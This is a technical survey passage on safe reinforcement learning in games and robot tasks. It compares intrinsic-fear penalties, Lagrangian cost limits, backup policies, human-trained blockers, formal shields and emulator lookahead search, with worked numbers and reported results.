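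The designer has to supply only a test that recognises a catastrophe after it has happened, the number k, and the fear factor λ. In Adventure Seeker, with k = 5 and λ = 40, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped dying within 14 episodes.

Like a detector's trigger distance, k must be large enough to warn the agent while it can still avoid failure. In Cart-Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, some runs failed because k was too small. The fear model raised the alarm exactly five moves before the pole fell, when it was already too late to prevent the fall. Lipton and colleagues used k = 20 instead. They noticed that in successful runs the model often gave values between 0.1 and 0.5, which warned the agent gradually.

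They then tested three Atari games, counting every lost life as a catastrophe, with k = 5 and λ = 0.5:

- In Asteroids, the agent with intrinsic fear scored higher and died less often than DQN.
- In Seaquest, it scored higher but died about as often.
- In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, ordinary DQN never earned any reward in the time allowed, while the agent with intrinsic fear learned to cross.

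The Seaquest result shows that an agent can use its improved skill to score points rather than to survive. The Freeway result reflects slow exploration more than safety, because the runs lasted only a few thousand episodes and ordinary DQN did learn to cross in Nikonova and colleagues' longer experiment.

No later bonus cancels the intrinsic fear penalty, so it can change which policy is best. Lipton and colleagues prove that if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy is in danger states at most a fraction ε of the time, training with an accurate fear model lowers average reward per step by at most λε. With λ = 0.5 and ε = 0.02, the loss is at most 0.01.

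The guarantee is weak in a game like Mario, where every route to the flag runs past Goombas and pits. If the best player spent a fifth of its steps in danger and λ were 5, the bound would be 1, which is the whole range of possible rewards. The fear model can also become outdated. It learns from deaths early in training, so it may keep penalising a distance from which the trained agent can easily jump.

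Lipton and colleagues designed the method for DQN, but an actor-critic agent can use it by subtracting the fear from its reward:

δ = r − λF(s′) + γV(s′) − V(s)

Suppose Mario runs towards a Goomba and earns a reward of 10, the states before and after the move both have a value of 20, and γ is 0.9. The ordinary error is 10 + 0.9 × 20 − 20 = 8, so the agent becomes more likely to keep running, even though it is about to die. If λ is 20 and the fear model gives the next state a danger of 0.7, the penalty is 20 × 0.7 = 14. This lowers the error to −6, so the agent becomes less likely to keep running.

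The danger memory would matter at least as much here as it does for DQN. A2C and PPO soon discard their experience, so the fear model would have to keep its own store of old deaths. The actor's preferences could still drift while Mario stays away from danger, but the fear model would penalise him as he approached a Goomba again, before he had to die to relearn to avoid it.

### Setting a limit instead of a price

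All these methods require the designer to choose the size of a penalty, and the calculations above show how easily that choice goes wrong. A constrained formulation replaces the penalty with a limit. The designer defines a cost that the program counts separately from the reward, such as the number of poisonous items the agent picks up, and decides how much of it is acceptable on average. The agent's task is then

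maximise V_r(π) subject to V_c(π) ≤ ξ

where V_r(π) is the expected return of policy π, V_c(π) is its expected cost, and ξ is the limit.

A common way to solve this uses a Lagrange multiplier, a penalty per unit of cost that the program adjusts during training. Call it μ. A second critic learns to predict future costs in the same way that the first predicts rewards, so every action has a reward advantage A_r and a cost advantage A_c. The actor learns from

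A = A_r − μA_c

After each batch of episodes, the program compares the average cost C with the limit and updates the multiplier with a step size η:

μ ← max(0, μ + η(C − ξ))

Suppose the limit is 5 poisonous items per episode, the agent has been picking up 9, the multiplier μ is 0.4 and η is 0.05. A shortcut through the poison has a reward advantage of 2 and a cost advantage of 4. Its combined advantage is 2 − 0.4 × 4 = +0.4, so the agent becomes more likely to take it. The multiplier then rises to 0.4 + 0.05 × (9 − 5) = 0.6, which lowers the combined advantage to 2 − 0.6 × 4 = −0.4, and the agent becomes less likely to take the shortcut. If the average cost later falls to 3, the multiplier drops to 0.5 and the agent can take slightly more risk.

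With a cost limit, the designer can state the requirement in the game's terms, and the program finds the right penalty multiplier. But the limit applies to an average, so a single episode can exceed it by a wide margin. The multiplier also rises only after the agent has exceeded the limit, so the method relies on violations during training to set the penalty.

Preventing a true catastrophe calls for a cost limit of zero, but then the multiplier can never decrease, because the average cost can't fall below the limit. Every accident raises the penalty permanently, and the penalty may grow so large that the agent stops playing.

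### Cost limits in a first-person game

*HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025) tested such methods in six environments built on the 1990s shooting game Doom. The agent has only a first-person view of the game to work from. In Remedy Rush, it collects health items while avoiding harmful ones, and each harmful item it picks up adds 1 to the cost. In Collateral Damage, it fires rockets at moving enemies, and the cost is the number of neutral characters it kills. Each environment has three levels of difficulty, and an episode lasts up to a minute.

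Tomilin and colleagues compared six versions of PPO. Each trained for 500 million steps, with five runs per environment:

- PPO ignores the cost.
- PPOCost subtracts the cost from the reward, as a fixed penalty.
- PPOLag adjusts a Lagrange multiplier.
- PPOPID adjusts it with a controller that also responds to the size of the current violation and to how fast the cost is changing.
- PPOSauté adds safety information to the state.
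- P3O builds a penalty for exceeding the limit into PPO's objective.

The constrained methods aimed for a cost of about 5 in Remedy Rush. The rewards below are those the agents earned before any deduction for cost:

| Method | Level 1 reward | Level 1 cost | Level 3 reward | Level 3 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 50.78 | 52.44 | 53.16 | 68.27 |
| PPOCost | 28.21 | 6.75 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| PPOLag | 36.37 | 5.25 | 8.02 | 9.74 |
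| PPOPID | 38.19 | 4.90 | 13.51 | 5.14 |
| PPOSauté | 20.50 | 9.18 | 1.17 | 3.50 |
| P3O | 37.90 | 4.78 | 14.29 | 4.19 |

The fixed penalty was too weak on the first level and far too strong on the third, where the agent collected almost nothing. That agent would rank as the safest in the table if cost were the only measure. The third level starts with 10 small health items instead of 30 and 80 harmful ones instead of 40, and the lights go out at intervals. Early in training, an agent wandering around this level mostly picks up harmful items, so with a fixed penalty it does best to avoid everything.

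Collateral Damage shows the same pattern. The PPOCost agent killed 24.04 neutral characters per episode on the first level. On the third, it killed only 1.35, but its reward fell from 68.71 to 3.93. PPOPID kept its cost close to 5 on both levels and earned a reward of 14.51 on the third. Tomilin and colleagues consider it arguably the most effective of the six methods. PPOLag stayed fairly close to its cost limits in most environments, but its multiplier fluctuated and it often earned less reward.

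Obeying the limit still reduced reward substantially. On the third level of Remedy Rush, PPOPID earned about a quarter of the reward that PPO did. Part of the loss came from excessive caution early in training rather than from the limit itself. When Tomilin and colleagues trained PPOPID for 100 million steps on each level in turn, it earned a reward of 18.82 on the third level, compared with 6.65 after 300 million steps on that level alone. The costs were 4.90 and 3.89, so the agent that started with easier levels used more of its cost allowance.

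The constraint helped in another environment, Armament Burden. The agent carries weapons to a delivery zone, and overloading adds to the cost and slows the agent down. On the third level, PPOPID scored 2.78 and plain PPO scored 1.99, even though the cost did not constrain plain PPO.

Tomilin and colleagues also tested whether better information would help, by replacing the picture in Armament Burden with one in which each type of object had its own fixed colour. PPOPID's reward on the second level rose by 21 percent at a similar cost. Like Milenov's distance signal, the colours gave the agent extra information without changing its reward function. But they were based on labels from the game engine, so they were correct, covered every object and showed where each one was.

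While training on the first level of Remedy Rush, PPOPID's agent first wandered at random, then collected items greedily at a high cost. As the penalty rose, it restricted its movements to get below the cost limit. It later began to move around freely again while keeping the cost low.

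## Backup policies and blockers trained on human interventions

With penalties and cost limits, a single policy has to learn both how to make progress and how to stay alive. A designer can instead divide this work between two controllers. The second controller can be a backup policy, which takes over in critical states, or a blocker, a classifier trained to copy a human overseer's decisions about which actions to stop. Both usually contain a trained network, so the designer must decide how to obtain training examples of dangerous situations.

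### A backup policy in Super Mario Bros

Folkers gave a Mario agent a normal policy for finishing the level and a safety policy for staying alive. When a colour-mask detector found a Goomba or a pit within 20 pixels of Mario, the program switched to the safety policy, and it switched back when neither was that close. The network didn't receive the distance as input, so the safety policy had to learn from the picture and its own reward.

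Folkers tried two versions of this reward. If D is the distance to the nearest threat in pixels, R the normal reward, ε the trigger distance of 20 and λ a weight of 0.99, the two versions are

positive: (1 − λ)R + λD

negative: −ε + (1 − λ)R + λD

For a normal reward of 3, they give:

| Distance to the threat | Positive version | Negative version |
|---|---|---|
| 5 pixels | 4.98 | −15.02 |
| 18 pixels | 17.85 | −2.15 |
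| more than 20 pixels (normal reward) | 3 | 3 |

Both versions give a reward 12.87 higher at 18 pixels than at 5, so within the danger zone they encourage Mario equally to keep his distance. When he leaves the zone, the reward rises from −2.15 to 3 under the negative version but falls from 17.85 to 3 under the positive one. The positive version therefore rewards the agent more for staying in danger whenever the distance in pixels is greater than the normal reward. Folkers's agent had limited opportunity to exploit this, because both of its actions moved Mario right and he could stay near a threat only if an obstacle held him up.

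The formulas also weaken the penalty for dying, which is part of the normal reward. Inside the danger zone, where Goombas and pits kill Mario, they multiply that reward by 0.01, so the penalty shrinks from 15 to 0.15. Under the negative version, an agent that can't get away may even lose less by dying quickly, since death ends the penalties.

Folkers compared five configurations. One agent had only the normal policy. In two others, the safety policy took over from an agent that acted at random, once with each version of the reward. The last two combined the safety policy with the normal policy, also once with each version. Folkers planned 15,000 episodes for each configuration, or about 24 hours of computing.

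The agent did not learn to earn more reward in any configuration. The random agent did surprisingly well because its only actions were "right" and "right and jump", so it jumped about half the time, which works fairly well on the first level.

Four of the five configurations had the same total number of deaths. The fifth, which combined the normal policy with the negative safety reward, had fewer. It was also the only one that got better at surviving critical states, but it did so by jumping over the first Goomba and then running against a pipe until time ran out. Folkers suggests that the negative reward for threats further on may have taught it to stop there. Because the agent never faced those later threats, its lower death count is weak evidence that the backup policy worked.

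### Why the experiment couldn't answer its question

Folkers tried to test whether a backup policy makes training safer by comparing how an agent learns with and without it. Neither agent learned to play, so Folkers concludes that the question remains open. Because two runs with identical settings could also produce very different policies, the differences in results between the two safety rewards are only suggestive.

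In longer runs, the agents either made no progress or suddenly collapsed into a policy that almost always chose the same action. The other action's probability fell to about 1.2 in 10 billion, so a collapsed agent had practically no chance of discovering its mistake. If it always chose "right and jump", the jump button stayed down, and Mario stopped jumping and usually got stuck at the first or second pipe.

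Folkers blames part of the trouble on an imbalance between the actor's and the critic's losses. The actor and critic shared most of their network, and the program trained it all on the sum of the two losses. The critic's loss started between 0 and 200 and grew to a range of 0 to 4,000, while the actor's shrank to between −1 and 1. The shared layers therefore learned almost entirely from the critic's loss.

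The gap arises because the critic's loss is the square of the temporal-difference error, while the actor's is only proportional to it. With an error of 30, the critic's loss is 900, while the actor's is about 21 in size if the action had a probability of 0.5 and 0.3 if it had a probability of 0.99. The gradients at the network's outputs, which drive the learning, are closer in size at a probability of 0.5, where the critic's is 60 and the actor's is 15. At 0.99, the actor's gradient drops to 0.3, so the actor has almost no influence on the shared layers once the policy has nearly settled on one action.

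Folkers tried other learning rates, discount factors, optimisers and action sets, without success. The final learning rate was 0.00000001, which delayed the collapse but also slowed any learning. A rate of 0.0001 over 40,000 episodes didn't help. The possible sign error in the actor's loss, mentioned in the first section, would also fit these results. Agents that got stuck made the episodes longer, and some experiments hit the server's time limit before they finished.

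Folkers could have used the recorded button presses that set the trigger distance as the backup, since replaying them from 20 pixels away always led to an escape. The backup would then have been a fixed override, with the drawbacks for learning described earlier. But Folkers could have tested, without needing the backup to learn, whether a takeover makes training safer.

### Backups that can escape before training starts

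Folkers recommends training the safety policy in advance, and researchers in robotics have done so. *Recovery RL* (2020) first uses recorded data to train a critic that estimates the risk of a given action in a given state. Under the switching rule, as stated in *MESA* (2021), the agent takes the normal policy's action if its estimated risk is at most a chosen limit, and otherwise uses the backup policy.

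This rule depends on the proposed action as well as the state. Folkers's program took control from the normal policy whenever Mario came near a Goomba, even if the normal policy was about to make him jump. A rule based on the risk of the proposed action would allow that jump, so the normal policy could practise escaping.

*SEVI* (2026), a method for physical robots, trains its backup policy on recordings of people steering a robot back to safety when it was close to failing. The policy therefore doesn't have to explore near danger, where exploration does the most damage.

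Even a backup that works creates a problem for an actor-critic agent, because part of the agent's experience comes from another policy. *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) shows that on-policy methods such as PPO make biased updates when they treat the backup's actions as the agent's own. Importance weighting can't correct this bias when a deterministic backup chooses continuous actions, such as the forces in a robot's joints, because its actions have no probability density to divide by.

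Their solution is to leave the backup's steps out of the actor's update but keep the rewards from those steps. The gradient becomes

E[G × Σ m(s)∇ln π(a|s)]

where G is the return of the whole episode, and m(s) is 1 when the agent is in control and 0 when the backup is. The derivation is short. The probability of an episode is a product of the agent's choices, the backup's choices and the game's responses, and only the agent's choices depend on the parameters that the actor is learning. The other factors drop out of the gradient.

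If Mario runs into the danger zone and the backup policy spends ten decisions getting him out, the actor receives no credit or blame for those decisions. But the lost time lowers the return, so the actor becomes less likely to run into the zone again. If a rescue doesn't lower the return, the actor doesn't learn to stay away.

Daneshmand and colleagues tested the method on three simulated walking robots, with ten runs on each. Compared with ordinary PPO, it reduced falls during training by factors of 255, 43 and 21, and its final reward was as good or better. On the Ant robot, 8.7 percent of takeovers still ended in a fall. The comparison assumes an existing, working recovery controller and a safe region marked out by a designer. The backup stays on after training. *Learning to Recover for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) similarly found that softer interventions made an agent gradually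 safer, but only hard intervention kept it safe throughout training.

### A network that copies a human overseer

A designer who has no working backup and can't write one may still recognise danger when it appears. Saunders and colleagues made use of this ability in 2017 with a scheme called human intervention reinforcement learning. It has three phases:

1. A person watches a new agent play for about 4.5 hours, with the game slowed down. If the agent proposes a catastrophic action, the person sends a safe one to the game and gives the agent a penalty in place of the reward. The program records every state and proposed action, and whether the person blocked it.
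2. The game pauses while a neural network, the blocker, trains on these records to predict the person's decisions.
3. The blocker takes over from the person, and the agent trains for another 12 to 24 hours at normal speed.

Saunders and Sastry served as the human overseers. The blocker received the agent's proposed action and colour images larger than those the agent received. In Pong, the program replaced every blocked action with "up".

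The blocker gives each action a score between 0 and 1, and the program blocks any action whose score exceeds a threshold. Saunders and colleagues set the threshold low enough to miss almost no catastrophes, accepting false alarms as a result. If the lowest score of any recorded catastrophe is 0.03, for example, a threshold of 0.02 blocks all the recorded catastrophes, but also every harmless action that scores above 0.02. The researchers suggest starting with a very low threshold and raising it until the agent is free enough to learn the game.

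The results depended on how varied the catastrophes were. In Pong and Space Invaders, the agents caused none of the stipulated catastrophes and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, oversight cut deaths on the first level 50-fold, from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame, but agents still died about 100 times per million frames.

The Road Runner blocker failed in situations unlike those in its training data. A classifier scores any picture, even an unfamiliar one, and an agent that keeps learning will keep reaching new situations. Label errors also weakened an earlier version of the blocker, which let the death rate reach 0.002. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting errors in its 20,000 training frames and retrained it, which reduced the rate to 0.0001. *SEVI* partly addresses unfamiliar situations by also calling the backup when its risk critic is too uncertain about an action.

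The catastrophes were all locally avoidable, and the person didn't need to react quickly because the program could slow the game. Saunders and colleagues note that the scheme doesn't suit tasks that must run at high speed.

### The penalised agent that forgot

To find out whether blocking was necessary, Saunders and colleagues trained other agents with the penalty alone after an initial phase in which a person blocked catastrophic actions, as before. These agents could then cause catastrophes, but received a penalty for each one. In Pong, the penalty exceeded the best possible return by 46 points, so no gain in the game could make up for entering the forbidden zone.

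The penalised agents caused far fewer catastrophes than agents without oversight, but they never stopped causing them completely. They also earned less reward than the blocked agents, so blocking didn't appear to make the games harder to learn.

An actor-critic agent might continue to enter the zone simply because it draws its actions at random and gives each some probability. It might also have forgotten that the zone is bad. Saunders and colleagues separated these explanations by counting how often the blocked Pong agent still attempted a catastrophe after mastering the game. They switched learning on or off, and had the agent either draw its actions at random from the policy or always take the most probable one. The table gives attempts per episode:

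| How the agent chose | Learning on | Learning off |
|---|---|---|
| At random from the policy | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

Removing the randomness didn't reduce the agent's attempts at catastrophic actions while it was still learning. The attempts became rarer only when learning stopped, which suggests catastrophic forgetting. In the ordinary A3C agent, the probability of a catastrophic action kept moving between one in a billion and 0.3, long after the agent had mastered Pong.

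This range may also explain why the agent without randomness did worst. An action with a probability of 0.3 can be the most probable of several. An agent that samples actions from its policy would choose it about 30% of the time, but one that always takes the most probable action would choose it every time until further learning corrected the policy.

Unlike the fear model in intrinsic fear, the blocker doesn't need continued training on old catastrophes to keep recognizing them, because its training ends before it replaces the human overseer. The agent can forget these catastrophes without losing this protection, as long as the blocker stays in place.

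A fixed blocker can also protect other agents. Saunders and colleagues applied a Pong blocker trained on one A3C agent to A3C agents with different networks and settings, a Double DQN agent, and an agent previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. It stopped every catastrophe, and all the agents still mastered the game. The person therefore has to label only once for each game. But transfer may be easier in Pong, because the blocker needs little more than the paddle's height and the direction it is about to move, which look the same whichever agent is playing. In Road Runner, the blocker was unreliable even for the agent it was trained on.

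### What human oversight costs

Saunders and colleagues estimate the overseer's time C as

C = t × ρ × N

where t is the time a person needs per observation, N is the number of catastrophes the blocker needs as examples, and ρ is the number of observations the person has to watch for each catastrophe. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, which gives about 15,900 seconds, or 4.4 hours.

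These numbers were small because the catastrophe was simple and the untrained agent kept attempting it. After about 200,000 frames, the agent had learned to avoid the zone, and ρ rose to around 100,000. If the agent had been that careful from the start, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days of nonstop oversight, or about 330 eight-hour workdays. Overseeing a safer agent takes longer because the overseer has to wait longer for each mistake.

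Harder games have the same problem, because the agent has to reach a danger before anyone can label it. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores many rooms and can die by walking off ledges. Saunders and colleagues estimated that agents of the time might need 100 million frames to reach all the rooms with ledges, and that watching them would take a person at least a year. They concluded that their version of the scheme would not scale to other Atari games, let alone to Minecraft.

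The blocker saves labour compared with supervising all of training. In a shorter 2018 version of the paper, Saunders and colleagues report that labelling about 40,000 frames of Space Invaders took 4 hours, and that the agent trained for 5 million frames. At that rate, full supervision would take 500 hours. They report 125 hours, which would be correct if each labelled frame represented four game frames.

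The proposed ways to reduce human labor each lower one term in the formula. A classifier that learns from fewer examples lowers N. An agent that seeks out catastrophes early on lowers ρ. The person could also take breaks while the agent is far from danger, but a program would then have to decide when to call them back, without ever missing a new kind of catastrophe.

### Labels or hand-written rules

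The argument for labelling is that hand-written rules don't scale to varied accidents, as Saunders and colleagues warn. *SafeDojo* (2026) makes a similar claim about robots that follow spoken or written instructions in the open world.

The Atari experiments don't test this claim, because they include no hand-written rule for comparison. In Pong, writing a rule would have taken much less work than labeling. A program that can read the paddle's position from the game's memory needs only one comparison to tell whether the next move enters the forbidden zone. Road Runner had the most varied catastrophes of the three games, and the blocker did not prevent all of them. A rule based on the distance between the bird and the Coyote would apply anywhere on the screen, including places absent from the training images, although it would miss deaths from other causes.

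Writing rules and labelling both take more work as the number of kinds of accident grows, but labelling also takes more work the rarer each accident is. A designer can write a rule about ledges in an afternoon without seeing an agent fall off one, while an overseer has to wait for an agent to reach each ledge. Rules are therefore better suited to rare accidents that are easy to describe.

Labels are more useful when a danger is easy to recognise but hard to define, or when the game doesn't give easy access to positions. An overseer can also notice a danger that nobody anticipated, if it comes up while they are watching. So Saunders and colleagues' warning is plausible for complex domains, but the estimates of human labour show that labelling one action at a time doesn't scale to them either.

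### Replacing the human labeller

Since 2025, researchers have tried to get the same knowledge from pretrained models. The survey *The Evolving Landscape of LLM- and VLM-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes language models and vision-language models as "virtual oracles" that could advise an agent in place of a human teacher. It adds that even occasionally correct advice can shorten exploration. A blocker must be much more reliable, because failing to block a single action can be catastrophic.

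Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, used CLIP, a model from 2021 that scores how well a picture matches a sentence. They gave it descriptions of safe and dangerous driving and had it score pictures from MetaDrive, a driving simulator. Its scores adjusted the training of a PPO agent with a cost limit but didn't block any actions. The table gives the share of test episodes whose cost was more than four times the limit:

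| Setting | Cost limit only | With CLIP's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14.0% | 32.7% |
| Medium | 26.0% | 28.0% |
| Hard | 31.6% | 19.4% |

The scores improved results in the hardest setting but worsened them in the easiest. Part of the improvement may come from cars that drove less. In the hardest setting, 28.6 percent of episodes with CLIP had no cost but very little reward, compared with 5.2 percent without it. In a separate racing environment, Tetteh and Fleming found no sign that CLIP's danger scores rose before a collision.

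A follow-up paper, *It Is Not Seeing the Hazard* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026), examines CLIP's scores around 130 collisions by racing agents that never received those scores. A measure based on the difference between the "safe" and "dangerous" scores fell about 20 steps before contact, but it fell most when the obstacles were still far away, and near obstacles the drop was too small to tell from zero. Negating the "safe" descriptions hardly changed the result. Tetteh and Fleming conclude that the measure mostly tracks how closely the picture resembles a car on a racetrack. A car that drifts off course no longer fits that description, and it often crashes soon afterwards.

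A newer model might do better than CLIP, but anyone using it as a blocker would have to test it the same way, on situations a person has labelled, so the human effort would then go into checking the model's labels.

Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, regard continuous human oversight as too great a burden to be feasible. Their method still relies on a person, but not to watch over the agent continuously. A network first learns to simulate a car-racing game from old recordings. A person then plays in this simulator for a few minutes, sometimes driving well and sometimes crashing on purpose. Later, the person compares pairs of short clips and states whether each clip is safe, and the program learns a reward from these answers.

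In the formula above, a person who crashes on purpose makes ρ small, because nobody has to wait for the agent to make mistakes. Training in a learned simulator also avoids real damage, but the old recordings it learns from must include some failures, or it can't simulate a crash.

Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, go back to rules but have a language model write them. The model receives a description of the task, the meaning of each number in the state, and the safety requirement in plain language. Its instructions are to write a function that labels states as safe or unsafe by a stricter standard than the requirement. The program tests this function on up to 100 known unsafe states, all of which it must flag, and then on safe data, where its false alarm rate must stay within a set range. If the function fails a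 test, the model gets the results and tries again.

The tests follow the order Saunders and colleagues used to set their threshold, which was first to miss nothing and then to reduce false alarms. A designer can check the resulting code line by line, which isn't possible with a blocker's network. Xue and colleagues report large reductions in safety violations on simulated robot tasks when the training data contained few or no unsafe examples.

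Catching all 100 examples is weak evidence that a function is reliable. Even if the examples were a random sample, the function could still miss up to about 3 percent of unsafe states, at 95 percent confidence. The method also needs the state to be described by named quantities, such as positions and speeds. For a game like Mario, someone would first have to build a detector to supply them.

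## Searching ahead in the emulator or a model before acting

A hand-written rule for Mario needs a detector for each kind of threat, a trigger distance and an action that leads to safety. If a program can simulate the game, the designer only has to state the safety property, such as "Mario must not lose a life". The program then tries actions in the simulation and blocks those that lead to an unsafe state. It needs no separate detector for turtles, because a turtle that would kill Mario in the game also kills him in the simulation. However, the method needs computing time and a simulation that matches the game.

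### Shields computed from a model

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) adapted an idea from formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves programs correct. Their shield blocks or replaces actions that would violate a safety property. A program computes the shield before training, using the property and a simplified model of the environment.

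Their main example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and up to 1 litre per second flows out. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change. The designer writes down only these facts and requirements.

The program then treats the problem as a game between the agent, which sets the valve, and an opponent, which chooses the flows within the stated limits. It finds all the states from which the agent can avoid a violation forever, whatever the opponent does. The shield allows an action only if it is certain to lead to one of these states.

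For the tank, this produces a shield that forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. This limit follows from the three-second minimum, during which up to 6 litres can flow in; the designer did not specify it. The game has 602 states, and computing the shield took less than a second.

A shield can work in two places:

- A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions before it chooses, so it works as an action mask.
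- A post-posed shield checks the action the agent has chosen and replaces it if it is unsafe, so it works as an override.

With a post-posed shield, as with any override, the designer must decide what the agent should learn about the action it proposed. Alshiekh and colleagues also let the agent rank several actions, and the shield executes the first safe one. In a small grid world with a moving opponent, the only agent to find the best route ranked three actions and received no penalty for the blocked ones.

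Alshiekh and colleagues also require "minimum interference", meaning that the shield forbids an action only if it could endanger safety. If the agent opens the valve at 94 litres, the outflow may well prevent an overflow, but the shield forbids the action because an overflow is still possible under the model. A cruder model rules out fewer dangerous outcomes, so the shield forbids more actions. *Follow the STARs* (2025) describes shields as intervening only if a violation will surely follow, which is a narrower condition.

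They also tested a shield in Seaquest, an Atari game in which a DQN agent steers a submarine. The submarine had to surface before its oxygen ran out, but it wasn't allowed to surface if it had plenty of oxygen and hadn't rescued any divers. The shield prevented all violations without changing the agent's performance. But it only had to track the depth, the oxygen and the number of divers, whereas a shield against every cause of death would also need a model of how the enemies move. Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), in *Approximate Model-based Shielding*, list this need for advance knowledge as a limitation of such shields, along with the amount of computation needed to construct them.

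### Using the emulator as the model

An Atari emulator already simulates the game exactly, so nobody has to write a model. Giacobbe and colleagues used it to build what they call a bounded-prescience shield, which applies their 43 safety properties. At each decision, the program does the following:

1. It saves the emulator's state.
2. It simulates the agent's own choices for H steps. If every state along the way is safe, it restores the saved state and lets the agent act.
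3. If the simulation reaches an unsafe state, the program goes back and tries other sequences of actions, labelling each state as safe or unsafe.
4. It restores the saved state and executes the action that the agent scores highest among those that start a safe sequence.
5. If there is no safe sequence, it executes the agent's original choice.

An action passes step 4 if at least one path of length H (or shorter, if the game ends) starts with that action and contains only safe states. The paper's introduction gives a far stricter condition, that every path starting with the action must be safe. If Mario stands three steps from a pit, he could still walk into it after almost any first action, so the stricter condition would block almost every action. The formal definition uses the weaker condition, and so does the researchers' conference poster, where the shield acts only if the agent's choice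 "unavoidably leads" to an unsafe state. In a game without chance, one safe path is enough because the agent can follow it.

The number of sequences grows exponentially with depth. With n actions there are up to nᴴ of them. The Atari console has 18 possible actions, while Folkers's Mario agent had two:

| Depth H | Sequences with 2 actions | Sequences with 18 actions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 5,832 |
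| 5 | 32 | 1,889,568 |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 3.6 trillion |

Suppose an emulator can simulate 10,000 steps per second (an invented figure). With 18 actions, searching every action sequence would take about 0.6 seconds per decision at depth 3, more than three minutes at depth 5 and about 12 years at depth 10.

Most decisions take far less time, because the agent's own choices are usually safe and the program can stop at the first safe sequence it finds. The search is slowest when no safe sequence exists, because the program has to rule out every one. Giacobbe and colleagues also save the unsafe paths found during one decision for the next, so the program doesn't search them again.

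A smaller set of actions allows a much deeper search. With Folkers's two actions and four frames per decision, 1,024 sequences would cover every possible choice over the next 40 frames, or about two thirds of a second of play.

### What the search repaired

Giacobbe and colleagues added a shield of depth 5 to two trained agents, DQN and IQN. Both agents then satisfied all the shallow properties without further training. A property is shallow if an agent can satisfy it by changing course shortly before a violation. In the paper's introduction, they report that a depth of 3 was enough to fix all the violations they considered simple.

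The shorter conference version covers 42 properties and six agents. Its four shallow properties concern the overheating gun in Assault, stepping off the court in Double Dunk, fuel in Gravitar and surfacing too early in Seaquest. Each of these held for at most four agents before shielding and for all six afterwards.

The shield helped much less with the 34 properties that Giacobbe and colleagues rated as difficult. Before shielding, 23 of these held for none of the agents, and afterwards 22 still held for none. In the longer paper's tests, 26 of the 43 properties failed in every DQN run with or without the shield, and 21 failed in every IQN run. The difficult properties that the shield repaired were mostly ones the agent already satisfied in most runs.

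Preventing a missed throw in Bowling would require searching hundreds of frames ahead, but agents trained for score already avoided such misses. Training failed to keep agents from overheating the gun in Assault, but search prevented this easily. Each method can therefore prevent some failures that the other doesn't, but neither helps when a danger is many frames away and training for score doesn't discourage it.

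The paper doesn't break down the shielded agents' marginally higher average score by game, so a gain in one game could hide a loss in another. The agents had also trained without the shield. According to *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023), adding a shield only after training can reduce performance more than training with it, because the agent may have learned a strategy that conflicts with the shield. That paper's tests included a bouncing ball and a car's cruise control, but no video games.

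### A threat just beyond the horizon

A search that is one step too short can fail completely. *Safer Deep RL with Shallow MCTS* (Kartal, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues, 2019) shows this with the example of a bomb in a corridor in Pommerman, a research version of the console game Bomberman. Players place bombs that explode after ten steps and kill anyone within range, including the player who placed them.

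In the worst case, an agent places a powerful bomb at the closed end of a corridor. It has nine steps before the explosion and needs all nine to get out of range. At each step, it can move in four directions or stay where it is, which gives 5⁹ = 1,953,125 possible sequences, only one of which saves the agent.

Suppose this agent has a bounded-prescience shield of depth 8. With nine steps left, no sequence of eight actions reaches the explosion, so the shield allows every action, including standing still. If the agent stands still, it has eight steps left but still needs nine to escape. The search now reaches the explosion and finds that every sequence ends in the flames. The shield then leaves the choice to the agent, which will die whatever it does. A search of depth 9 would have found the way out with nine steps left and blocked every other action.

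Like a last-moment rule, the search must therefore detect danger while the agent can still escape. This is harder when the unsafe label comes late. For example, if a game reduces the life counter only after Mario has fallen off the screen, the search has to cover the whole fall, unless the designer labels Mario as unsafe once he drops below the edge of the pit.

The shield that Alshiekh and colleagues compute accounts for the whole future, while a search in the emulator covers only a few steps. But the shield relies on a simplified model, whereas the emulator reproduces the real game.

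### Tree search as a teacher in Pommerman

Pommerman is hard for ordinary agents because they need bombs to win but tend to kill themselves with them. Kartal and colleagues calculated that, on a typical starting board, an agent moving at random after placing a bomb has about a 40 percent chance of dying in the explosion. At that rate, only 8 percent of agents would survive five bombs. Agents commonly learn never to place bombs, which keeps them from blowing themselves up but gives them no way to attack.

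Kartal and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible futures. Each simulation follows the most promising branch explored so far, adds one new position, and continues from there with random moves. The program then updates its estimates for all the positions on that branch. After 75 or 150 simulations, it executes the action it has tried most often. They capped the tree's depth at 25 steps, compared with five in the Atari tests. But 75 simulations cover a tiny fraction of the sequences in the corridor, so the search can easily miss the only way out.

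The search did not act as a shield. Kartal and colleagues trained an A3C agent on 24 processors, and in most tests the search chose the actions on just one of them. There, the actor trained on an additional loss:

−(1/N) Σ ln π(aᵢ|sᵢ)

where aᵢ is the action the search chose at step i, and N is the length of the episode. Minimising this loss trains the actor to copy the search, just as an actor can learn to copy an override. On the other 23 processors, the agent acted freely and could still blow itself up, but it benefited from the demonstrations through the shared network.

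The search was cautious when it played alone. *Action Guidance with MCTS for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a later version of the paper, reports 200 games on a small board against an opponent that never moved. With 75 simulations per move, the search killed itself in only four games. It won 88 and tied the other 108 because it failed to hit the opponent before time ran out.

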